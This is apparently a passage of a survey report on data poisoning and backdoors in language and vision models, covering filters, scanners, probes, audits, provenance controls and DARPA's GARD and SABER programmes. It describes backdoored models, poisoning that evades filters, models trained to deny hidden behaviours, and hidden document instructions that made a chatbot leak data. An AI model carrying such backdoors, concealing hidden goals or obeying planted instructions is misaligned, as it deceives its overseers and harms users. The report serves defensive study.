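| Model | Training text | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Chance that a random check of 10,000 documents includes any poison |
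|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 7,100 | 30% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 | 10% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 | 3% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 | 1.6% |

A defence that works only when at least 0.1% of the data is poisoned would not work on the largest dataset unless an attacker planted 155,000 documents, but an attacker needs only 250. Adding clean text increases this difference and makes a random check less likely to find a poisoned document.

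Filters that look for a cluster of unusual records have the same problem. At a poisoning rate of 0.00016%, the gap that the spectral signatures proof requires grows from the 24σ needed at 1% to about 1,900σ. (The comparison is rough, since the proof concerns records that share a label.)

A filter that evaluates each document separately doesn't depend on the poisoning rate in this way. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 1.5 million clean documents in the largest dataset, so even if it caught all 250 poisoned ones, only one flagged document in 6,200 would be poisoned. That is too many to check by hand, but a developer with that much text could discard all the flagged documents.

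Even a filter that caught only 60% of 250 poisoned documents would probably have stopped the attack, since it would have left 100, which was too few in these experiments. An attacker who expects a filter can add more documents, but they would need to plant 5,000 to get 250 past a filter that catches 95%. Anthropic argues that attackers are limited mainly by their access to the training data, and calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model.

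Access may be easier than that suggests. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of training text.

Levine and Feizi's voting method guarantees protection against a number of poisoned records rather than a share of the dataset, but it is a poor fit for language models. A guarantee against 250 inserted documents requires at least 501 separately trained models. Each would learn from about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the smallest dataset in the study. The guarantee also applies only to votes on a label, so it does not cover open-ended answers.

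### Phantom Transfer

Filtering individual records works only if poisoned records look different from clean ones. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning data in which they don't seem to. The records look like ordinary short answers, but a model trained on them develops a preference for a person, country or religion chosen by the attacker.

The team fine-tuned four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, on datasets based on a standard collection of 52,000 instructions. The team then asked each model 50 versions of the question "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

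Two of the filters flagged no more than 6% of the poisoned records. One looked for unusually frequent words. The other used a language model as a judge, and its stronger version gave the judge a full description of the attack and its target. The weaker versions of these filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean records, so they hardly distinguished poisoned text from harmless text.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after each of the 11 defences. (The paper's total appears to include the first row, a control that removed records at random.)

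| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of records | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, tuned with a clean version of the dataset | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
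| Paraphrasing of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE, another filter based on unusual representations | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on known poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The preference persisted under every defence for at least three of the four targets. But two defences weakened it more than the paper's word "marginal" suggests. Paraphrasing cut the average across the four targets from about 60% to 33%, and the classifier to 32%. Each figure comes from 50 questions, so a difference of ten percentage points could easily be chance.

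Unlike the 250-document backdoor, this attack depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. A set with 2,000 poisoned records out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Clean answers to ordinary questions can presumably counteract a general preference but not a rare trigger. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and a version with a trigger was half poisoned. An owner who buys fine-tuning data from several unrelated suppliers would therefore be harder to attack than one who relies on a single supplier.

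Draganov and colleagues also tested only mild behaviour. They did not try to make models write faulty code or ignore safety rules, and they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice the poison.

They recommend combining checks on where data came from, statistical checks of whole datasets, and audits of the model after training. For audits, they suggest tools that inspect the model's internals, such as by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning. Their own experiments used only audits based on the model's answers. When they directly questioned models whose preference did not depend on a trigger, a GPT-5 judge flagged a problem in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. These audits did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

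### Filters against more ordinary poison

The same filters worked well on other attacks. On a backdoor dataset whose trigger was an inserted nonsense word, the word-frequency filter found every poisoned record without flagging a clean one. The basic judge also found them all, with a false positive rate of 6%. In a harder test, the team mixed 1,035 records containing a hidden code with 1,035 ordinary ones. A judge given the codebook removed every coded record and kept all the others, but a real defender would rarely have the codebook.

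The hidden code copied an attack that other researchers had designed to escape checks on individual records, so a judge without the codebook might well have missed it. The nonsense word was much easier to spot. Filtering therefore seems worthwhile against careless or crude poison, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that the data is safe.

Attackers can also use words that belong in the text. *SCOUT* (2025) describes triggers made from ordinary medical vocabulary. Filters that look for odd language tend to miss these triggers, so the paper proposes a defence that measures how strongly each word pushes a model towards a particular answer. It reports good results for classifiers but leaves text generation and adaptive attackers to future work.

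### Clean training after the poison

Developers usually fine-tune a model in several stages, and clean data in later stages may undo the effect of earlier poison. In Souly's language-switching test, training on clean text for at least 1,700 further steps slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed into the training data.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found a much stronger effect. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2%) was enough to create a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. The team then trained the models on pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. When these pairs were clean, the backdoor's success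 rate fell to nearly zero in every model, whether the team used DPO or PPO, two common training methods.

But the backdoor was still there. An attacker who had poisoned only 0.5% of the refusals could restore it to nearly 100% with DPO by also poisoning up to 1% of the answer pairs. Without the earlier poison, the small model used for this comparison needed 2% of the pairs poisoned to reach 100%. With PPO, poisoning 5% of the pairs achieved little by itself but revived a backdoor from the earlier step. A test between the two steps can therefore make each source of data look safer than it is.

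Backdoors planted in pretraining may last longer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of models' pretraining data, then put the models through a full sequence of clean fine-tuning. One of two kinds of poison survived in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the other left a much weaker backdoor. The models misbehaved on at most 0.06% of prompts without the trigger.

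The two studies may disagree partly because their goals differed. Sanderson's clean pairs taught the models to avoid the kind of harmful answers that the backdoor made them give, whereas general fine-tuning may never affect the behaviour that an attacker has planted. A rate of 0.1% is also about 600 times the share that 250 documents made up in the largest model's data, so the result doesn't show that poison at the smaller share would survive.

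### Scanning the finished model

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains how it works.

1. The scanner prompts the model with the markers that normally structure a conversation, to draw out memorised poison.
2. It collects pieces of text that might be triggers.
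3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and looks for two signs. The model may concentrate on the added text almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output may become unusually predictable.
4. It ranks the candidates. An incomplete trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective, with a low false positive rate. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most of six models whose backdoor made them write varied insecure code. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so it cannot be used on closed commercial models.

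The first step can fail when the trigger is a meaning instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for a broader test in *ToxScreen*. In this test, the defender knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The simplest method added each of about 24,000 tokens to a set of prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests.

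That result is less useful in practice because the testers had put the trigger on the list. A real defender could try each token on its own, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases. Gradient-based search, which many trigger inversion methods use, never recovered the planted trigger, but it found other phrases that made the models misbehave.

Hughes and colleagues also noticed that some poisoned models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers truthfully, differed by up to ten percentage points from those of a clean model trained in the same way. They suggest treating such a difference as a warning sign, but the defender in their scenario has no clean model to compare against.

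In a partial test of adaptive attackers, the team trained backdoors that kept the model's behaviour on normal prompts as close as possible to the original. A disguised backdoor that made answers negative had an average success rate of about 68%, excluding the failed 8-billion-parameter models. For a backdoor that stopped refusals, success fell to about 9%, compared with 39% without the disguise. Disguising a backdoor can make it harder to plant. The team did not report how well its detectors found the disguised backdoors.

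### Probes and audits

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model processes a prompt. It can detect when a backdoor is about to activate, even if nobody has found the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes reached a ROC-AUC above 0.99 on the sleeper-agent models, including probes built from general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger. The attacker had not trained the backdoor to evade probes, and the paper warns that such training might succeed.

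*LLM Forensics* (2026) provides similar evidence for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. Internal features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. Some of these features did not control the behaviour, so removing the features that detect the trigger may not remove the backdoor.

Auditors can also question a model without knowing what they are looking for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a particular country, and taught them to deny it. An AI investigator with auditing tools was best at finding the behaviours when other models helped it write varied prompts. Success depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour, and stronger adversarial training against confessing made the audits harder. Few of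 the other tests described here used models trained to resist examination.

Knowing the unwanted behaviour isn't always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behaviour to triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Misleading a model through its documents

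None of these scanners would find a false document in an archive, because the model that reads it may be clean. The document can contain instructions for the model or false information. ExecutiveGov describes an experiment in which hidden instructions made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. In another, researchers used the same technique to take control of a smart-home system.

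Deleting a poisoned document normally ends the problem, unless the model has saved information from it. Some AI agents keep notes between conversations, and *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies documents that plant false entries in those notes. The model's weights don't change, but a false entry can still affect answers after the document is deleted. The owner therefore has to clean the agent's memory as well as the archive.

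When these attacks succeeded, the vulnerable models attended more to the malicious passage relative to the rest of the document. The study also reports that activation probes transferred between models, which makes them more practical for detection. The most informative parts of the attention mechanism differed between models, so a monitor based on them would have to be prepared separately for each model.

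### What is known about the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov reports that a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. In follow-up research, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network.

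These findings document an attempt to influence models and show that the network's pages reach some chatbot users. They don't establish that the pages changed any model's weights, because a chatbot with web search can cite articles published after its training ended.

Researchers could separate the two effects by asking the same questions with web search switched off and comparing models trained before and after the network's articles appeared. Developers could also search their training data for the network's web addresses. Finding them would not prove an effect, since the model might have learned the same claims from other sites.

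The figure of 250 documents is of little use in this case because it applies to a rare trigger that clean text doesn't contradict, while claims about a war compete with a large amount of other reporting. A developer can block the network's addresses in web search immediately, but any influence on the weights would remain until the model was retrained or repaired.

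## Military field tests and controls on the source of data

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Pravda network has changed a chatbot's weights, and even less is public about the models in military vehicles and drones. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has set up two programmes on attacks against such models. GARD produced tools for testing defences in the laboratory. SABER plans to test attacks in the field, but no results seem to be public as of early October 2026.

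### GARD and its testbed

DARPA announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) in 2019. It is separate from the method of the same name for repairing CLIP models. DARPA (2019) illustrated the problem with a self-driving car whose software read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. That is an evasion attack, but GARD's tools also cover poisoning.

According to DARPA's page on GARD, existing defences worked only against particular attacks and were often tested with simple measures that might have little to do with security. The programme aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and a testbed for measuring those defences in set scenarios.

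According to DARPA (2021), researchers use the testbed, Armory, to run known attacks against a defence in one scenario, then change the scenario to see whether the result holds. Armory takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open software library that predates GARD. Cinà and colleagues found that few libraries offer poisoning attacks and defences, and that ART offers the most.

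*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey that GARD helped fund, reported that the poisoning literature lacked controlled comparisons. DARPA observed that developers often expect a defence to work against many attacks, then discover that a minor change defeats it. Google Research therefore added deliberately flawed defences to the public release so that people could practise finding the faults.

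The poisoning results linked to GARD come from laboratory papers, such as Geiping and colleagues' work on training against simulated poison. DARPA's pages describe the tools but report no test of a poisoning defence on military equipment. In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that DARPA had passed new defensive capabilities from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. A year later, DARPA was still looking for a way to test AI systems already in use.

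### SABER's red team

DARPA's *SABER* calls the operational risks to battlefield AI "largely unknown". Researchers usually test attacks in simulations or in physical settings that are far more controlled than a battlefield. The SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) began in March 2025 with a call for proposals. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme to build a red team, a group with permission to attack a system as an enemy would.

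On the red team, contractors devise attacks and build a shared toolkit, and government staff carry out the attacks. The blue teams supply the vehicles and drones. The attackers can use physical objects, adversarial machine learning, hacking and electronic warfare, but the attack must affect the AI, so jamming a radio link for its own sake doesn't qualify.

The programme manager's briefing for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), marks eight points where the red team could attack.

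| Point of attack | What the red team does | Is it data poisoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings during data collection | Changes the scene so that recordings mislead the model | Yes |
| Sensors | Manipulates them directly | Only if the owner later trains on the readings |
| Link from the sensors to the data store | Corrupts the feed | Only if the owner later trains on the data |
| Database | Breaks in and alters the data | Yes |
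| Model in development | Changes the model directly | No, its training data stays the same |
| Feed to the model in use | Degrades it | No |
| Model in use | Probes it for information | No |
| Surroundings during use | Adds a trigger or an adversarial patch | A trigger completes a backdoor attack, a patch is evasion |

The range is much wider than in most of the laboratory studies, where the attacker starts with access to the training set, whereas SABER's attackers have to gain that access themselves. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and storage around it.

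Poisoning is only one part of the programme, and possibly a small one. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder asked whether the blue teams would definitely retrain their models on data that the red team had poisoned. DARPA promised to test poisoned data pipelines but did not guarantee retraining. Without retraining, a test can show that false records reached the database, but not that they would make a vehicle behave incorrectly.

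DARPA also told bidders that it is not interested in defence under SABER, although the red team will share what it learns with the blue teams. The headline of Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) is therefore misleading, and the article itself describes a contract to find weaknesses. Even if SABER succeeds, it may provide little evidence of how well filtering or adversarial training works in the field.

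### Two exercises and one score

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| Task | Cross rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
| Sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras, possibly thermal imaging |
| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions completed |

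Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of at least a week. The red team's knowledge of the system will range from complete to almost none. This could help settle how much an attacker gains from inside knowledge, which laboratory studies mostly assume.

DARPA will score the red team's effectiveness, R, with the formula

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

Here P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 10 km/h under attack, so P is 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5, R is 2. If the three weights are equal and T and C stay the same, an attack that slows the vehicle to 5 km/h raises R to 2.4, a 20% increase. DARPA wants the third experiment in each exercise to improve on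 the first by this much, and the fourth to improve on the first by 40%.

However, halving the preparation time would also raise R to 2.4, with no more damage to the vehicle. Readers therefore need P, T and C separately. The formula may also disadvantage poisoning, because poison has no effect until the owner retrains the model, while a printed patch works as soon as it comes into the camera's view. For the drone, Bastian lists the mission failure rate as the figure under attack. Taken literally, this would give a more effective attack a lower score, so the formula presumably needs the success rate under attack instead.

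The experiments used to score attackers could also measure a defence. The red team could run the same poisoning attack on two copies of a vehicle's model, one trained with a filter and one without, and compare the speeds. DARPA's published plans do not include this comparison.

DARPA expected to start work in November 2025. The first contracts to become public were for BAE Systems ($3.9 million, February 2026) and the software company Kitware ($4 million, May 2026). Kitware (2026) says it will develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests over two years. The plan sets aside four months for preparation, so even if work started on time, the ground-vehicle exercise would run until about December 2026. DARPA must approve any publication, and much of the work is secret, so detailed results may never appear.

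SABER also leaves out large language models, but CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports that the US Army already uses one in exercises. According to its military and industry sources, Anthropic's Claude runs the interface of Maven, a system for analysing battlefield data. An officer at the African Lion exercise in Morocco said a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years ago had taken three minutes. This field result concerns speed and provides no evidence about poisoned data.

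### The case for controlling the source

Nobody has published field tests of detection, but owners can make their data harder to poison. In May 2025, agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on how to do this, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

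Controls on the source of data check whether a record came from an approved supplier and has not changed since, whereas filters look for records that seem unusual. The main tool is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single pixel in a photograph changes its code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same code.

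For the vehicle classifier, the recommended procedure would look roughly like this:

1. The air force checks a new batch of photographs and labels for false or malicious records, and discards anything suspicious.
2. It computes the hash and signs it with a private digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify who signed the batch, but can't forge a signature.
3. It stores the batch in a database that accepts new entries without overwriting old ones. If an analyst crops a photograph or corrects a label, the new version gets its own entry and the analyst's signature.
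4. Before each training run, a program verifies the database. If the check fails, training stops and staff look for the change.

The signature in step 2 matters because an intruder who can alter the photographs may also be able to replace an unsigned hash. The database needs similar protection. One common design includes the previous entry's hash in each new one:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\Vert\,e_i)$$

where H is the hash function, eᵢ is the new entry and the double bar means joining the two together. Altering an old entry then changes every later hash, so the intruder can't tidy up after changing one label.

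If an intruder relabelled a single armoured vehicle in the database as a truck, the hash check would detect the change, but no filter described earlier would reliably find one false label among 100,000. The check works equally well whether the intruder alters one record or half of them. This is especially useful when an attack needs only a small, fixed number of records, as in the study that planted a backdoor with 250 documents.

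The records of origin also help after an attack. If the air force learns that one contractor supplied false labels from March to May, it can find every photograph from that contractor and every model trained on them, then retrain from an earlier version of the data. Without those records, it might have to discard everything.

### Data from the web

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each buyer downloads the pictures separately. If a website's domain registration expires, an attacker can buy the domain and put different pictures there. The NSA reports that an attacker could often buy control of enough pictures to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. To guard against this, the publisher can list a hash for each picture, and the buyer can discard any download that doesn't match.

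Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can insert a false statement shortly before a page is copied. The copy will keep the statement even if an editor removes it from the page minutes later. Copying pages in random order, or holding back edits until someone has reviewed them, would make this harder.

Hashes are little use for pages that a developer collects from the open web, because there is no approved original to compare them with. The guidance suggests accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes an attack harder, but it also discards accurate information found on only one site. The guidance advises organisations that can't check web data properly to avoid it for now.

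Buyers of finished models should ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised records. A developer can honestly certify this even if the data contains undetected poison. The agencies accept that filtering at this scale is best-effort and that they can't yet prescribe exact methods.

The guidance recommends source controls in addition to detection, not as a replacement for it. Like the TrojAI programme's final report, it recommends using several defences together, including filtering data before every training run and combining several models. It also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, but the 250-document study casts doubt on that advice for rare triggers. The guidance gives no measurements of how much its controls reduce successful poisoning.

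### When the signature is valid and the data is false

A signature shows who approved a record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the record is true.

| What happens | Does the signature check fail? | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes a stored label | Yes | Restoring the signed version |
| An authorised analyst signs false labels | No | A second person who labels a sample independently |
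| An enemy captures a camera with its signing key | No, until the owner cancels the key | Reporting the loss quickly and quarantining recent pictures |
| A camera photographs a decoy | No | A different kind of sensor, or a visit to the site |
| A website published false information from the start | No | Independent sources |

Insiders are probably the hardest problem. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' AI. He considers recruiting an adversary's engineer the most effective route, but also the most difficult and dangerous. His article is an opinion piece and cites no such operation, but the reasoning applies equally to defenders, because an engineer who is allowed to sign data can make poisoned data appear legitimate.

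Access controls and logs limit what one insider can do. If labellers can change only their own batches and a second employee must approve each batch, an attacker needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. The log may later identify the account that entered a false label, but it won't stop the first model from learning that label.

A chain of signatures cannot protect against decoys because the deception happens before the first signature. If an enemy parks trucks disguised with armoured hulls where drones regularly collect training pictures, the camera records the scene accurately and labellers may sign the wrong label in good faith. SABER's first point of attack covers this case. The malware study showed a similar problem with files. The altered programs would have passed a hash check because they were exactly what the attacker had uploaded.

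The water plant has the same weakness. A signed message from a level sensor proves that the reading came from that sensor. If the attacker controls the sensor, a false reading reaches the training data with a valid signature. The plant therefore still needs the physical checks on flows and levels.

### Attack or malfunction

AI systems also fail without an attacker, so owners can't attribute every bad decision to a false record. *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a RAND Europe study for the UK Foreign Office published on 29 September 2026, examines how attacks on AI in the military and critical infrastructure could affect relations between states. One of its main concerns is that a government may be unable to tell a deliberate attack from a malfunction, and may then blame the wrong state or retaliate over an accident.

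The 2025 guidance includes a rule of thumb that a slow decline in performance is more likely to be caused by drift, and an abrupt change by an attack. The slow poisoning in the water-plant experiments would pass as drift under this rule. Harmless changes can also be abrupt, as in the guidance's example of a data source that switches from miles to kilometres.

Signed versions of the data and models allow a better test. Suppose the vehicle classifier suddenly misses several armoured vehicles.

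1. Analysts run the same photographs through earlier versions of the model to find out when the errors began.
2. They list the records that entered the training data just before then.
3. They retrain without those records. Results vary between training runs, so they repeat this several times and compare the outcome with retraining on all the data.
4. If the errors disappear only when the records are missing, analysts examine those records and trace their origin.

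This can show that certain records caused the errors, but not why somebody supplied them. A tired labeller and a saboteur can produce the same false label. Even if the log links the records to one account, an outsider may have stolen its password. RAND adds that non-state groups can increasingly carry out such attacks, which makes it harder to identify who was responsible.

RAND also warns that some command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attack on the conventional part might accidentally affect the nuclear part, and the victim might take it as preparation for a nuclear strike. RAND recommends that governments agree beforehand on communication channels and limits, share information about incidents with allies, and review serious cases afterwards.

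For the systems themselves, it advises recovery plans and fallback options. The vehicle classifier's owner could keep an earlier signed model ready, along with the data needed to retrain it. An earlier model is safe only if it predates the poisoning, so the owner should keep several. If none can be trusted, people have to do the model's work. By the officer's estimate from Morocco, that could make some decisions 40 to 60 times slower, and a unit that never practises without the AI may do even worse.

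These findings come from five scenarios, not real attacks. Scenarios can show how a mistake might escalate, but not how often poisoning happens or how likely escalation is. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, which draws on interviews, a workshop and its own scenarios, concludes that military AI adds no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability to existing cyber risks but leaves more room for error and miscalculation. The two studies largely agree, though both depend on what experts expect to happen.

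### The record of real incidents

Reports about attacks on AI often mix poisoning with false inputs, experiments and ordinary errors. For instance, the Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns about corruption of military data. It also describes how the US military almost boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system drew on intercepted communications and public information. The article doesn't allege that anyone had planted false data, so the incident belongs with AI errors.

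| Case | Kind of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, Gmail's spam filter, VirusTotal | Incidents | People have fed false data to civilian online services |
| Pravda network | Documented attempt | Chatbots cite its pages, but an effect on their weights is unproven |
| Water and chemical plants | Recordings and simulations | Slow poisoning can hide an attack from a detector that keeps retraining |
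| Chinese ship | Reported AI error | Analysts can act on a false lead from an AI system |
| SABER | Planned field tests | No public results yet |
| RAND and Atlantic Council studies | Scenarios | An attack or malfunction could lead to miscalculation |

None of these is a confirmed case of poisoned training data in a fielded military or industrial system. DARPA states that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI, including evasion as well as poisoning, in operational settings. Its statement can't rule out secret operations, since an attacker whose backdoor works has strong reason to hide it, and a military that finds one will probably classify the discovery.

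Some owners may also have missed poisoning because they had no way to recognise it. A plant that overwrites its training data at each retraining, or an air force that keeps only its latest model, can't compare the current version with earlier ones. It would probably record a successful attack as a malfunction.
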